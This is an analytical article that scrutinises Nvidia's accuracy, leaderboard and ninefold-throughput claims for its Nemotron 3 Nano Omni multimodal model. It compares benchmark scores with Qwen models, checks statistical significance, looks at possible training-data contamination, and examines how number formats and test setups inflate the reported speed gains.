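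Nvidia has some evidence on one change, the switch from cutting images into tiles to processing them whole. It trained versions of the predecessor that differed only in this respect through the first two stages. The average over ten benchmarks was 75.0 with tiles and 74.8 with whole images. On OCRBench-V2, a test of reading text in images, the whole-image version scored higher in Chinese (45.3 against 40.5) but lower in English (57.6 against 61.4).

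Nvidia traced a smaller loss, on the original OCRBench, to the fact that the tiling method enlarges small images. Enlarging whole images in the same way recovered that loss but left the English score at 57.6. Omni scores 65.8 on the English test, above its predecessor's 62.0, so if the English loss also occurred in Omni, something else must have made up for it. Results for a version of Omni with tiles could show whether the new image processing helps or hurts the model, but Nvidia doesn't report any.

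## Accuracy scores against rival models

Nvidia compares Omni's accuracy with that of its predecessor and two Alibaba models, Qwen3-Omni and the newer, closed Qwen3.5-Omni Flash. Qwen3-Omni is the closest match because it has open weights, takes the same four kinds of input and has the same nominal size (30 billion parameters, 3 billion active). Omni clearly beats it on long documents and on operating a computer, and the two are close on most other tests. Qwen3.5-Omni Flash scores higher than Omni on video, both with and without sound.

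### What the tests ask

MMLongBench-Doc contains 1,082 questions about 135 PDF documents, which average 47.5 pages (Ma, Zang and colleagues, 2024, *MMLONGBENCH-DOC*). Some questions can be answered from one page, some require several, and some have no answer in the document. According to the project's slides, *MMLongBench-Doc*, a language model extracts a short answer, such as an integer, from each response, and fixed rules then score it.

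*OCRBench v2* (Fu, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) tests how well a model reads text in single images. It has 10,000 questions in English and Chinese, covering 23 tasks. A model may have to copy a table into a structured format, do a calculation printed in the image, or "spot" text by giving the words and their coordinates. The researchers also keep 1,500 images private so that developers can't train on them.

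OSWorld has 369 tasks on a working desktop computer, such as changing a setting or editing a spreadsheet. The model receives screenshots and responds with clicks and keystrokes. A script checks whether the computer ended up in the right state. The benchmark tests planning as well as perception, so it covers more than the sub-agent role Nvidia intends for Omni.

WorldSense has 3,172 multiple-choice questions about 1,662 videos, designed to require both sound and picture (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025, *WorldSense*). In one example, the picture shows which fruit a man is holding, but only the sound makes clear what he is doing with it. The videos average 141 seconds, slightly more than the two-minute limit in Omni's model card.

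DailyOmni also tests sound and picture together, with 1,197 multiple-choice questions about clips of 30 or 60 seconds. For example, a model might have to identify what was on the screen when a speaker used a certain phrase.

VoiceBench uses nine groups of spoken requests to test a model's general knowledge and reasoning, and whether it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. In the instruction group, a speaker might ask for an answer under a certain number of words.

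### The scores

The figures below come from Nvidia's technical report, *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni*. For the predecessor, and for Qwen3-Omni on DailyOmni, the table gives the higher of the scores with and without reasoning.

| Benchmark | Omni, reasoning off | Omni, reasoning on | Predecessor | Qwen3-Omni | Qwen3.5-Omni Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLongBench-Doc | 46.1 | 57.5 | 38.0 | 49.5 | 53.6 |
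| OCRBench v2, English | 65.8 | 67.0 | 62.0 | – | – |
| OCRBench v2, Chinese | 52.0 | 52.7 | 44.2 | – | – |
| OCRBench (earlier version) | 88.3 | 86.6 | 85.6 | 86.0 | 89.1 |
| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 85.1 | 81.0 | 85.4 | 81.7 | – |
| DocVQA (single document pages) | 93.3 | 95.6 | 94.7 | 95.3 | – |
| ChartQA (charts) | 89.9 | 90.3 | 89.8 | 89.5 | – |
| CharXiv (reasoning about charts) | 49.1 | 63.6 | 41.7 | 61.1 | 64.4 |
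| MMMU (university subjects with images) | 55.2 | 70.8 | 67.8 | 75.6 | 76.9 |
| MathVista-Mini | 71.9 | 82.8 | 75.5 | 80.0 | 82.9 |
| ScreenSpot-Pro (finding items on a screen) | 59.3 | 57.8 | 5.5 | 59.7 | – |
| OSWorld | – | 47.4 | 11.1 | 29.0 | – |
| Video-MME (video without subtitles) | 70.8 | 72.2 | 66.0 | 70.5 | 77.0 |
| WorldSense | 55.2 | 55.4 | – | 54.0 | 57.8 |
| DailyOmni | 74.5 | 74.1 | – | 73.6 | 81.8 |
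| VoiceBench | – | 89.4 | – | 88.8 | 87.8 |
| MMAU (speech, music, other sounds) | 74.6 | – | – | 77.5 | 80.4 |
| Short recordings, word error rate (lower is better) | 5.95% | – | – | 6.55% | – |
| Long talks, word error rate (lower is better) | 3.11% | – | – | 2.4% | – |

Nvidia doesn't say whether it ran the Alibaba models itself or copied published scores. The missing entries in the Flash column suggest that it copied at least the Flash scores. Different prompts or frame settings could therefore account for some of the smaller differences between models.

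Omni leads Qwen3-Omni by 8 points on MMLongBench-Doc, but only with reasoning on. With reasoning off, it scores 46.1, below Qwen3-Omni's 49.5. Even with reasoning on, an agent that reads contracts would get about two in five such questions wrong. *SynthDocBench* (2026) notes that the best results on MMLongBench-Doc are still far below those on single pages. Omni's scores fit that pattern, as it gets 95.6 on the single-page DocVQA test.

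Omni's lead on OSWorld is larger, at 18.4 points. Nvidia trained the model on several large computer-use datasets, including AgentNet, and these probably taught it which action to take next. Better vision doesn't seem to explain the lead, since Omni scores no higher than Qwen3-Omni on ScreenSpot-Pro, which only tests whether a model can locate an item on the screen. Nvidia doesn't state how many steps it allowed per task, which can affect OSWorld scores considerably.

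Omni trails Qwen3-Omni by 4.8 points on MMMU, which requires subject knowledge as well as vision. That gap matters less for a model that reads screens for a planner. Omni's 2.9-point deficit on MMAU and its weaker transcription of long talks, with about 31 errors per thousand words compared with Qwen3-Omni's 24, are more relevant to Nvidia's intended uses. Alibaba's older Qwen2.5-Omni did badly on long talks in the speech-processing competition described earlier, but Qwen3-Omni evidently doesn't have that problem.

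On short recordings, Omni has the lower error rate on five of eight datasets. Both models make many errors on business speech. Omni gets about 11% of words wrong on both AMI, a set of recorded meetings, and Earnings22, a set of company earnings calls. Nvidia concludes that Omni outperforms the Qwen family in speech recognition, but the Flash model has lower error rates on both parts of LibriSpeech (1.3% against Omni's 1.57%, and 2.4% against 2.96%). LibriSpeech is the only speech recognition dataset for which Nvidia lists Flash's scores.

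Omni's lead on VoiceBench comes from one group of questions, on following instructions, where it scores 88.7 and Qwen3-Omni scores 80.6. Qwen3-Omni is slightly ahead on average across the other eight groups, at 89.9 against 89.5.

On text-only tests, Omni beats Qwen3-Omni on competition mathematics (82.1 against 73.7 on AIME 2025) and scores about the same on graduate-level science (72.2 against 73.1 on GPQA). Nvidia also reports a lead of almost 16 points on the general knowledge test MMLU-Pro, with Qwen3-Omni at 61.6. That looks too low for a model that scores 73.1 on GPQA, a harder test, so Nvidia may have used a score from Qwen3-Omni with reasoning turned off.

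Nvidia also claims significant improvements over the predecessor "across all benchmarks". Most of the gains are large, but with reasoning off, Omni scores slightly lower than its predecessor on MMMU, DocVQA and TextVQA. The predecessor's best TextVQA score is also higher than Omni's.

### Where reasoning lowers the score

Turning reasoning on lowers Omni's scores by 4.1 points on TextVQA, 1.7 on OCRBench, and between 0.6 and 1.5 on the three ScreenSpot tests. Its predecessor's TextVQA score dropped more, by 9.3 points.

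These tests mostly require the model to read a few words or find one item. Reasoning can't help much with that, and it can lead the model to change a correct first reading or rephrase words it should have copied. Nvidia doesn't offer its own explanation. By contrast, reasoning raises the score by 14.5 points on CharXiv, 15.6 on MMMU and 31.9 on OCR-Reasoning, where the model has to work something out from the text it has read.

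A planner that uses Omni should therefore decide for each request whether to turn reasoning on. A question like "Where is the submit button?" is answered better and faster with reasoning off, while "Which quarter had the highest margin?" is better answered with it on.

### Which differences exceed chance

A benchmark is a sample of the questions its makers could have asked, so every score has a sampling error. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For Omni's score of 74.5% on the 1,197 questions in DailyOmni, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points.

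The difference between Omni's and Qwen3-Omni's scores is subject to the error in both. If those errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, or about 1.8 points. By the usual 95% standard, the scores must differ by at least 1.96 times that, or about 3.5 points, for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

The next table applies this calculation to Omni's scores with reasoning on.

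| Benchmark (number of questions) | Rival | Omni's lead | Lead needed | Exceeds chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (369) | Qwen3-Omni | +18.4 | 6.9 | Yes |
| MMLongBench-Doc (1,082) | Qwen3-Omni | +8.0 | 4.2 | Yes |
| MMLongBench-Doc (1,082) | Qwen3.5-Omni Flash | +3.9 | 4.2 | No |
| MathVista-Mini (1,000) | Qwen3-Omni | +2.8 | 3.4 | No |
| Video-MME (2,700) | Qwen3-Omni | +1.7 | 2.4 | No |
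| WorldSense (3,172) | Qwen3-Omni | +1.4 | 2.4 | No |
| DailyOmni (1,197) | Qwen3-Omni | +0.5 | 3.5 | No |
| WorldSense (3,172) | Qwen3.5-Omni Flash | −2.4 | 2.4 | Borderline |
| MMMU (900) | Qwen3-Omni | −4.8 | 4.1 | Yes |
| Video-MME (2,700) | Qwen3.5-Omni Flash | −4.8 | 2.3 | Yes |
| DailyOmni (1,197) | Qwen3.5-Omni Flash | −7.7 | 3.3 | Yes |

The 2.9-point deficit on MMAU would be larger than chance is likely to produce if Nvidia used all of the roughly 10,000 clips it mentions. Many developers instead report scores on a 1,000-question subset, where a gap of that size could be due to chance.

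The calculation is too strict in one respect. The models answered the same questions, so only the questions that one got right and the other got wrong contribute to the difference in their scores. With reasoning off, Omni leads Qwen3-Omni on DailyOmni by 2.6 points, or about 31 questions. If the models' errors were unrelated, they would disagree on about 470 questions, and a lead of 31 could easily be chance. If they disagreed on only 240, the standard error of the difference would fall from 1.8 to 1.3 points, and the same lead would just exceed what chance would usually produce. Nvidia hasn't published the individual answers, so outsiders can't count the disagreements.

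In another respect, the calculation understates the uncertainty of a single score, because it treats every question as independent. MMLongBench-Doc has about eight questions per document, and a model that misreads a document may get several of them wrong.

Sampling error also doesn't cover differences in settings, which can change scores by more than the leads. For example, Nvidia gives two conflicting sets of results for NVFP4, the smallest version. On both DailyOmni and WorldSense, one set is below Qwen3-Omni's scores and the other is above them, so users of this version can't assume that it keeps Omni's narrow lead on video with sound.

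### "Topping six leaderboards"

In its launch announcement of 28 April 2026, Nvidia credits Omni with "topping six leaderboards" for documents, video and audio. Nvidia doesn't name the leaderboards, date the rankings or list the models they included. The same sentence compares Omni with "open multimodal models", so Nvidia may have meant first place among open models only.

The six are probably those Nvidia names in its technical blog post: MMLongBench-Doc, OCRBench v2, WorldSense, DailyOmni, VoiceBench and MediaPerf. Nvidia's other descriptions are more modest. The technical report places Omni "at or near the top" of the first five, and Nvidia's forum post *Introducing Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* calls it best in class on only four, leaving out OCRBench v2 and MediaPerf.

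Omni doesn't lead all six among all models:

- On MMLongBench-Doc, the best of 19 models on the official *MMLongBench-Doc Leaderboard* has 61.9, against Omni's 57.5. It is a closed omni model with 456 billion parameters, released in November 2025, five months before Omni.
- On OCRBench v2, Omni is second in English with 65.8, behind the closed KDL Frontier with 68.1, and eleventh in Chinese with 59.0. These are the rankings in the March 2026 edition of the official leaderboard, *ocrbench v2* (2026), the newest on the project's site. Omni is first among the open models in English, but several open models beat it in Chinese, including Qwen3-Omni with 60.0.
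- On WorldSense, Hong and colleagues list Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Pro at 65.1 and the open video-SALMONN 2+, which has 72 billion parameters, at 56.5. Omni's best score is 55.4.
- On DailyOmni, Qwen3.5-Omni Flash leads Omni by more than 7 points in Nvidia's own table.
- On VoiceBench, Omni has the highest score of the three models Nvidia compares, by 0.6 points.
- On MediaPerf, Nvidia claims first place for speed and for the cost of one task, neither of which is a measure of accuracy.

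Nvidia's claim is easiest to defend if it covers only open omni models of similar size and, for OCRBench v2, only English. Even then, of the two document tests and three audio tests, only MMLongBench-Doc shows Nemotron with a lead over Qwen3-Omni, its closest competitor, that clearly exceeds chance by the calculation above. That calculation doesn't apply to Nemotron's 4.5-point lead in English on OCRBench v2, because the benchmark averages scores from several kinds of task.

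Comparing only omni models also leaves out strong open models that don't process sound. In *OCRBench-V2 (en)*, the tracking site LLM Stats lists Alibaba's Qwen3-VL 32B Thinking at 68.4 in English, above the 67.0 Nvidia reports for Omni. The site is a weaker source than the official leaderboard, which doesn't include the Qwen model. Still, a company that only needs to read documents has no reason to consider only omni models.

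### The "% improvement" column

Nvidia's model card has a table of Omni's gains over its predecessor, with a column headed "% Improvement". The usual formula divides the gain by the old score. Nvidia divides it by the new one:

- Usual formula for OSWorld: (47.4 − 11.1) / 11.1 = 327%
- Nvidia's formula: (47.4 − 11.1) / 47.4 = 76.58%

Nvidia's formula could never show an improvement of 100%, however low the old score was. The mistake understates Omni's gains. The card lists 33.91% instead of 51% for MMLongBench-Doc, and 35.06% instead of 54% for CharXiv. Its figure of 33.87% for OCR-Reasoning is wrong even by Nvidia's formula, which gives 37.38%.

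Nvidia's choice of scores makes some of Omni's gains look larger. The card uses the predecessor's results with reasoning on, although that model often did better with reasoning off. On OCRBench v2 in English, the card compares Omni's 67.0 with 54.8, a gain of 12.2 points. The predecessor's better score was 62.0, which reduces the gain to 5 points. The difference in points between the models' best scores is a safer guide than the percentage column.

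### Benchmarks among the training data

The model card lists ChartQA, DocVQA, TextVQA, InfoVQA, RefCOCO and GPQA among Omni's training datasets, and Nvidia also reports scores on all six. If the training data included the test questions, Omni could have memorised the answers. Nvidia says it used evaluation benchmarks "separately" but doesn't specify which portions of these datasets it trained on.

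Most of these datasets come with separate portions for training and testing, and the sample counts in the card give some indication of which ones Nvidia used:

- TextVQA has 34,602 samples in the card, exactly the number of questions in its official training portion. Nvidia tested Omni on the validation portion, so the two almost certainly don't overlap.
- DocVQA has 35,759 samples, which fits within its training portion of about 39,500 questions.
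- ChartQA has 111,602 samples, more than three times the number of questions in the entire original dataset. Most must be new or repeated questions, and the count doesn't reveal which charts they concern.
- GPQA has 7,657 samples, all converted to speech. The original has only 448 questions in its main set and no training portion, because its makers intended it purely as a test.

GPQA is the most worrying entry. Nvidia may have used the name for new science questions in the same style, or it may have made many spoken versions of the real ones. Omni scores 0.8 points below the text model it is based on, so its score is no evidence of memorised answers. This is weak reassurance, because answers learned from speech may not help much with written questions.

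The private images in OCRBench v2 provide better evidence. Fu, Kuang and colleagues took the public questions largely from 81 existing academic datasets, so a model trained on those datasets could have an advantage. The official leaderboard evidently uses the private images, because its scores for older models differ from the published scores for the public questions. Omni scores 65.8 on the English leaderboard, the same as Nvidia reports for the public questions with reasoning off, and its Chinese score is 7 points higher than Nvidia reports. If Omni had memorised many of the public answers, it should have done worse on the private images.

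Training on the official training portion of a dataset is normal, and Alibaba may have done the same with its models, so the overlap doesn't show that the comparison with Qwen3-Omni is unfair. Omni was still trained on the same kinds of pages and questions as those in the test. Its score of 95.6 on DocVQA is good evidence that it can read similar scanned pages, but a company whose forms look different should expect a lower score.

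Two other tests may favour Omni. Nvidia spent months adjusting its document training data based on MMLongBench-Doc scores, so Omni may do better on that test than on other long documents. Most WorldSense videos come from YouTube, as do many of the videos Nvidia trained on, so some could be in both sets. Training on a video wouldn't give Omni the answers to questions written separately about it, but it could make the scene easier to recognise. Nvidia could check for overlap by comparing video identifiers, but it hasn't reported doing so.

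## The claim of nine times higher throughput

Omni and Qwen3-Omni score about the same on many accuracy tests, so speed is a large part of Nvidia's case for Omni. The "nine times" in the launch announcement refers to the total text one GPU can produce when serving many users at once with questions about long videos. For a single user, Omni generates text 2.4 to 2.9 times as fast as Qwen3-Omni.

### Throughput at the same interactivity

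A GPU can answer many requests to a language model at once. In SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, which accompany a public benchmark of AI hardware, throughput is the number of tokens a GPU produces per second across all users, and interactivity is the number each user receives per second.

Adding users usually raises the total, because the GPU can read the model's weights from memory once and use them for everyone. But each user's text arrives more slowly. In Alibaba's *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025), the model generates 75 tokens per second for one user, 63 for each of four users and 53 for each of six, so the total rises from 75 to 318.

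To compare two models at the same interactivity, a tester does the following with each:

1. Measure the speed with one simulated user.
2. Add users step by step, and record the total and the rate per user each time.
3. Find the total at which each user's rate has fallen to a chosen floor, which was 50 tokens per second in Nvidia's main test. The floor usually lies between two measured points, so the tester interpolates, as SemiAnalysis' *Pareto frontier* explains.

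The result is the ratio of the two totals, which is a sound method. SemiAnalysis' *Throughput* points out that a system can have the highest maximum throughput while serving each user too slowly for a real-time product.

The method can turn a modest lead for one user into a large lead at the floor. Suppose a model needs a fixed time to produce the next token for everyone, plus some extra time for each user. These figures are invented:

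| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed time per round | 1.8 ms | 3.5 ms |
| Extra time per user | 0.2 ms | 1.5 ms |
| Rate with one user | 500 tokens/s | 200 tokens/s |
| Users served at 50 tokens/s each (20 ms per round) | 91 | 11 |
| Total output at that floor | 4,550 tokens/s | 550 tokens/s |

Model A is 2.5 times as fast for one user but produces 8.3 times as much output at the floor. Its advantage is far larger in the extra time per user than in the fixed time, which accounts for most of each round when there is only one user. The extra time matters much more when there are many users.

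The result also depends on where the tester sets the floor. At 150 tokens per second, model A could serve 24 users and model B only 2, so A could serve 12 times as many. With a floor above 200, model B couldn't serve anyone.

Omni probably resembles model A because a GPU has to read each user's whole KV cache for every new token, and Omni's cache is small. At 50,000 tokens of context, it is only about 0.2 GB per user, including the Mamba-2 states. Qwen3-Omni's language model is a pure transformer, so the GPU has to read more data for each additional user.

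### Nvidia's results

Nvidia gives these results in *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni*:

| Measurement | Compared with | Omni | Other model | Omni's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total output at 50 tokens/s per user, long video | Qwen3-Omni | – | – | 9× |
| Total output at 50 tokens/s per user, many documents | Qwen3-Omni | – | – | 7.5× |
| Rate for a single user | Qwen3-Omni | over 500 tokens/s | 175–210 tokens/s | 2.4–2.9× |
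| Time to first token, many documents | Qwen3-Omni | about 1.3 s | over 2.5 s | about 2× |
| Total output at the same interactivity | Predecessor | – | – | 3× |
| Rate for a single user | Predecessor | over 500 tokens/s | 250 tokens/s | 2× |

Nvidia's technical blog post gives slightly different values for the first two rows, up to about 9.2 times for video and 7.4 times for documents.

Nvidia used the largest figure in the title of its launch announcement, "up to 9x More Efficient AI Agents". In the body, it claims nine times the throughput of "other open omni models with the same interactivity", leaving out "up to" and the restriction to long video. The plural "models" is also misleading, because Qwen3-Omni is the only omni model from another company in these speed tests. A chart caption in the vLLM post more accurately refers to "an alternative open omni model".

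The Decoder named Qwen3-Omni as the comparison model and kept the condition about interactivity. Mujtaba, in *NVIDIA Lines Up Foxconn, Palantir, and Oracle Behind Nemotron 3 Nano Omni*, wrote instead that the model makes agentic AI "9x Faster". But at the minimum interactivity level, users of both models receive text at the same 50 tokens per second. One GPU can serve about nine times as many users at that speed with Nemotron as with Qwen3-Omni.

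"Nine times more efficient agents" also goes beyond the measurement, because an agent needs a planner as well as Omni. If perception accounts for half of an agent's computation, reducing that half by a factor of nine reduces the total by a factor of only 1.8.

In a forum post introducing the model, Nvidia lists about 3 times higher throughput and 2.75 times lower compute for video reasoning, but doesn't name the model it compares Omni with. The throughput figure matches Omni's lead over its predecessor. The origin of the compute figure is unclear.

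### The setup

Nvidia ran all the tests on a single B200, one of its data-centre GPUs, under these conditions:

- **Software:** a development build of vLLM from 19 April 2026, with EVS at 50%
- **Number formats:** NVFP4 for Omni and its predecessor, and FP8 for Qwen3-Omni
- **Text:** 50 tokens in and 8,000 tokens out
- **Long video:** 512 frames of 512×512 pixels
- **Many documents:** 32 images of 1024×1536 pixels

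Omni converts each page image into 1,536 tokens, so the 32 pages come to about 49,000. The video comes to about 42,000 after Conv3D and EVS. Those two steps apply only to video, so they can't explain Omni's 7.5 times higher throughput on documents, but they may explain why its lead on video is larger. Nvidia gives no token counts for Qwen3-Omni and doesn't make clear whether EVS also pruned that model's video.

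Nvidia also reports that Omni reaches 5,000 tokens per second on the documents at maximum concurrency. If that is the most it can produce, it can serve at most 100 users at 50 tokens per second each. Given Omni's lead of 7.5 times, Qwen3-Omni could then serve at most 13. A company that never has more than ten such requests at once might therefore need only one GPU with either model, so choosing Omni would not save it money on hardware.

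Each of those users waits a long time. At 50 tokens per second, an answer of 8,000 tokens takes 160 seconds to write.

Nvidia doesn't appear to have chosen an unusually slow configuration for Qwen3-Omni. That model can also produce speech, which would have slowed it down, but according to *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (2026), vLLM could run only the part that writes text. The tutorial measured that part at 168 tokens per second, close to Nvidia's range of 175 to 210.

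However, Omni's best speed and accuracy figures come from different versions. Nvidia measured speed with the NVFP4 version, but the main accuracy scores it reports match those of the BF16 version. The NVFP4 version may score about 3 points lower on videos with sound.

### NVFP4 against FP8

Running Omni in NVFP4 instead of FP8 reduced the data read from memory for each token, and the B200 has circuits for fast 4-bit arithmetic. Some of Omni's lead must come from using NVFP4, but Nvidia's figures don't show how much.

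Nvidia measured the effect of NVFP4 on Omni itself, in a task that requires reasoning about a single image. At 150 tokens per second per user, the GPU produced 18,200 tokens per second in NVFP4 and 2,400 in BF16, a gain of about 7.5 times. Dividing the 9 by this 7.5 would leave a lead of only 1.2 times over Qwen3-Omni. That calculation is wrong because the two ratios come from different conditions:

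- **The starting format:** The 7.5 is the gain over BF16. Qwen3-Omni ran in FP8, which already has half as many bits.
- **The floor:** The 7.5 applies at 150 tokens per second, not 50. A higher floor can inflate the ratio, as it did in the example above, because the slower version is closer to its limit.
- **The input:** A single image takes up far fewer tokens than 32 pages or 512 frames. With long inputs, the GPU spends more time on the vision encoder, which stays in BF16 in every version, and on the users' caches.

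The file sizes also suggest that 7.5 times overstates the typical gain. The BF16 version is 2.9 times as large as the NVFP4 version, so reading fewer bytes can't by itself explain a 7.5-fold gain. The rest must come from faster arithmetic, better software and the choice of floor.

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a later Nvidia report, has a more suitable figure. With a minimum speed of 50 tokens per second, Nemotron 3.5 Super has 2.43 times as much throughput in NVFP4 as in BF16. If Omni gained no more than that from the smaller step between FP8 and NVFP4, it would have at least 3.7 times the throughput of Qwen3-Omni on video and 3.1 times on documents when both use the same format. This is only a rough estimate, since Super has four times as many active parameters as Omni and Nvidia tested it on a different task, a simulated agent session of 20 turns.

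The closest test in equal formats points to a similar figure. In *Nemotron 3 Nano*, Nvidia compared Omni's text model with Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, a text model of the same nominal size and general design as the one in Qwen3-Omni. Both ran in FP8 on one H200, an older GPU, with 8,000 input tokens and 16,000 output tokens. Nvidia tried two serving programs and used the faster one for each model. Omni's text model had 3.3 times the throughput of Alibaba's. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* reports that this lead grows with longer sequences, and the inputs in the Omni tests were five to six times as long. But Nvidia doesn't state that it held the rate per user equal in the text test.

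A lead of at least 3 times in equal formats is therefore likely, but the evidence doesn't establish that it would be 9.

The comparison with the predecessor avoids this problem because both models ran in NVFP4. Omni's lead over the predecessor grows only from 2 times for one user to 3 times at the floor, whereas its lead over Qwen3-Omni grows from under 3 times to as much as 9. This may be partly because the predecessor is also a Mamba hybrid, so additional users slow it down less than they would a transformer.

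Nvidia could measure how much the number format contributes to the lead over Qwen3-Omni by running the same test with its FP8 version of Omni. If the lead stayed near ninefold, the format would hardly matter. If it fell to fourfold or fivefold, the format would account for a factor of about 2. A second run with EVS off would show how much the pruning contributes.

The answer matters most to companies with H100s and other older GPUs, which have no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic. A company with a B200 may care less, because if it can't find a good 4-bit version of Qwen3-Omni, it has to choose between Nemotron in NVFP4 and Qwen3-Omni in FP8.

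### Short answers

A perception sub-agent often has to write only a sentence or the coordinates of a button. The test's 8,000-token answers are more typical of long reasoning, though they are plausible because reasoning is on by default. When reasoning is off, as it should be for a question about where to click, generation speed matters much less.

The table uses Nvidia's single-user figures to estimate the total wait for an answer to a question about the 32 pages. It assumes that Omni takes 1.3 seconds to produce the first token and then generates 500 tokens per second, while Qwen3-Omni takes 2.5 seconds and then generates 190 tokens per second.

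| Length of answer | Omni | Qwen3-Omni | Omni's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 1.3 s | 2.6 s | 1.9× |
| 200 tokens | 1.7 s | 3.6 s | 2.1× |
| 8,000 tokens | 17.3 s | 44.6 s | 2.6× |

With many users, shorter answers should reduce the lead much more. At 5,000 tokens per second, Omni finishes an 8,000-token answer every 1.6 seconds on average, while Qwen3-Omni would finish one about every 12 seconds at the 7.5-times ratio. With 20-token answers, both GPUs would spend nearly all their time processing pages. Judging by the delays before the first token, Omni's lead would then probably be closer to 2 times than 7.5 times. This is uncertain because a busy server can prepare one request while it works on another.

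Writing speed matters even less for long videos. In Nvidia's experiment with Conv3D and EVS, the NVFP4 version took 5.1 seconds to produce its first token for a 512-frame video. At 500 tokens per second, a 200-token answer would add only 0.4 seconds. The BF16 version took 5.3 seconds, so the number format also makes little difference here. Nvidia doesn't report this delay for Qwen3-Omni on video, so there is no published basis for claiming that Omni answers short questions about long videos nine times as fast, or even twice as fast.

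### "Not a synthetic benchmark artifact"

In its technical blog post, Nvidia says the improvement "is not a synthetic benchmark artifact" and reflects the model's efficiency "in real agentic workloads". Nvidia attributes the improvement to Omni handling all perception in one model and activating only the experts it needs.

Qwen3-Omni is also a single omni model and a mixture of experts, so neither feature explains a lead over it. The lead could come from Omni's Mamba-2 layers, its video compression, its number format or how well vLLM runs each model.

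The setup doesn't resemble an agent workload either. An agent that operates a computer makes many requests, usually with a growing history of earlier steps, and gets short replies. In Nvidia's test, every request had the same 50 tokens of text and the same amount of visual material, and got an 8,000-token answer. There was no planner, and Nvidia mentions no tool calls or later turns. Nvidia's 20-turn test of Nemotron 3.5 Super is closer to how agents work.

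Nvidia is right that the lead is at least partly real, because its text model also beat a similar Qwen model when both ran in FP8. But the size of the lead depends heavily on the test. Omni's own speed also varies with the input, from 18,200 tokens per second with one image per request to no more than 5,000 with 32 images on the same type of GPU.

### Newer rivals and newer software

Qwen3-Omni came out in September 2025, seven months before Omni. According to the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), Alibaba's newer model uses a hybrid architecture that greatly reduces the work of reading the KV cache and allows more simultaneous users, so Omni's advantage over Qwen3.5-Omni is probably smaller. Nvidia's claim covers only open models, and Qwen3.5-Omni is closed, so outsiders can't run the two on the same GPU.

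Nvidia's later results also suggest that newer rivals have narrowed the gap. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* reports that, at the same minimum of 50 tokens per second, Nemotron 3.5 Super leads Qwen3.5 122B-A10B by 2.34 times and Qwen3.8 Flash-Next by 1.90 times. Both ratios are far below 9, though they don't apply directly to Omni because Super is a larger model and takes no audio.

Newer measurements of Qwen3-Omni show how much its speed depends on input length. The *vLLM-Omni Technical Report* (2026), which describes a vLLM extension for omni models, tested Qwen3-Omni's text part on one H200, with 2,500 tokens in and 900 out. With one user, the average answer took 3.66 seconds, or about 250 tokens per second after the first token. With 32 users, it took 13.67 seconds, or about 69 tokens per second for each user. The model could therefore serve at least 32 users above Nvidia's floor on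 an older GPU, compared with the 13 or fewer implied by Nvidia's document test. The main reason is probably that Nvidia's inputs were about 20 times as long. The report didn't test Nemotron, so it doesn't provide a new ratio.

Software updates can also change such comparisons. SemiAnalysis lists an update to SGLang that raised the output of another model, DeepSeek R1, from 508 to 907 tokens per second per GPU on the same B200s. Some changes speed up one task but slow another. In the vLLM-Omni tests, a new way of running Qwen3-Omni cut the time for spoken answers with 32 users from 75 to 40 seconds but increased the time for text-only answers from about 14 to 16.5 seconds.

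Nvidia's ratio applies to one development build of vLLM from April 2026. No published test appears to have repeated the comparison at the same floor with a later version of vLLM or a newer open omni model.

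## Tests and reports from outside Nvidia

The ninefold lead Nvidia claims for Omni comes from its own test. The closest thing to an outside check is MediaPerf, where Omni's lead over an open rival is much smaller. The outside results for Omni's text skills, from Artificial Analysis, differ sharply from Nvidia's on two tests.

### Video speed and cost on MediaPerf

MediaPerf tests models on jobs that media companies need done, such as tagging and summarising videos. Coactive, which helps these companies search their video libraries, runs the benchmark. NAB Show (2026), the organiser of a broadcasting trade fair, published a summary of an interview with Coactive's co-founder Will Gaviria Rojas nine days before Omni's release. The summary lists the development of MediaPerf as part of Coactive's collaboration with Nvidia. Nvidia is therefore citing a benchmark that it had a part in, though this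 doesn't make the results wrong.

In its technical blog post, Nvidia claims the highest throughput on every MediaPerf task and the lowest cost for "video-level tagging", but gives no figures. The developer Jangwook Kim, in *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Nano Omni*, gives some for two of the tasks. Omni tagged 9.91 hours of video per hour of computing and summarised 10.79. For the other models, Kim gives only how many times slower they were, which implies roughly these speeds:

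| Hours of video per hour of computing | Omni | Qwen3-VL | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging | 9.91 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Summarising | 10.79 | 4.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

At these speeds, Omni would tag an archive of 10,000 hours in about 42 days of continuous running, and Qwen3-VL would take about 109.

Kim wrongly attributes Nvidia's ninefold claim to MediaPerf. The claim comes from Nvidia's separate test at equal interactivity, and none of the MediaPerf ratios is above 6. Kim also puts the memory needed for the FP8 version at 25 GB, although the file alone is 33 GB. The guide relies on published documents and includes no speed tests by Kim, so its MediaPerf figures are second-hand.

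The most useful comparison is with Alibaba's open Qwen3-VL. Omni was 2.6 times as fast at tagging and 2.7 times at summarising. This smaller lead is compatible with Nvidia's ninefold one, because tags and summaries are much shorter than the answers in Nvidia's test. But Qwen3-VL comes in several sizes, and Kim doesn't specify which one Coactive tested. A lead of 2.6 times would be impressive against a version with 3 billion active parameters but not against a much larger one. Qwen3-VL also doesn't process sound, so it had less to do if Omni received the soundtracks.

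The ratios for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro are harder to interpret. Both are closed models that customers reach over the internet, so how fast a company can process its archive with them depends on how much hardware OpenAI and Google assign to each request and how many requests they let a customer send in parallel. "An hour of computing" therefore probably means something different for them than for a model running on a known GPU.

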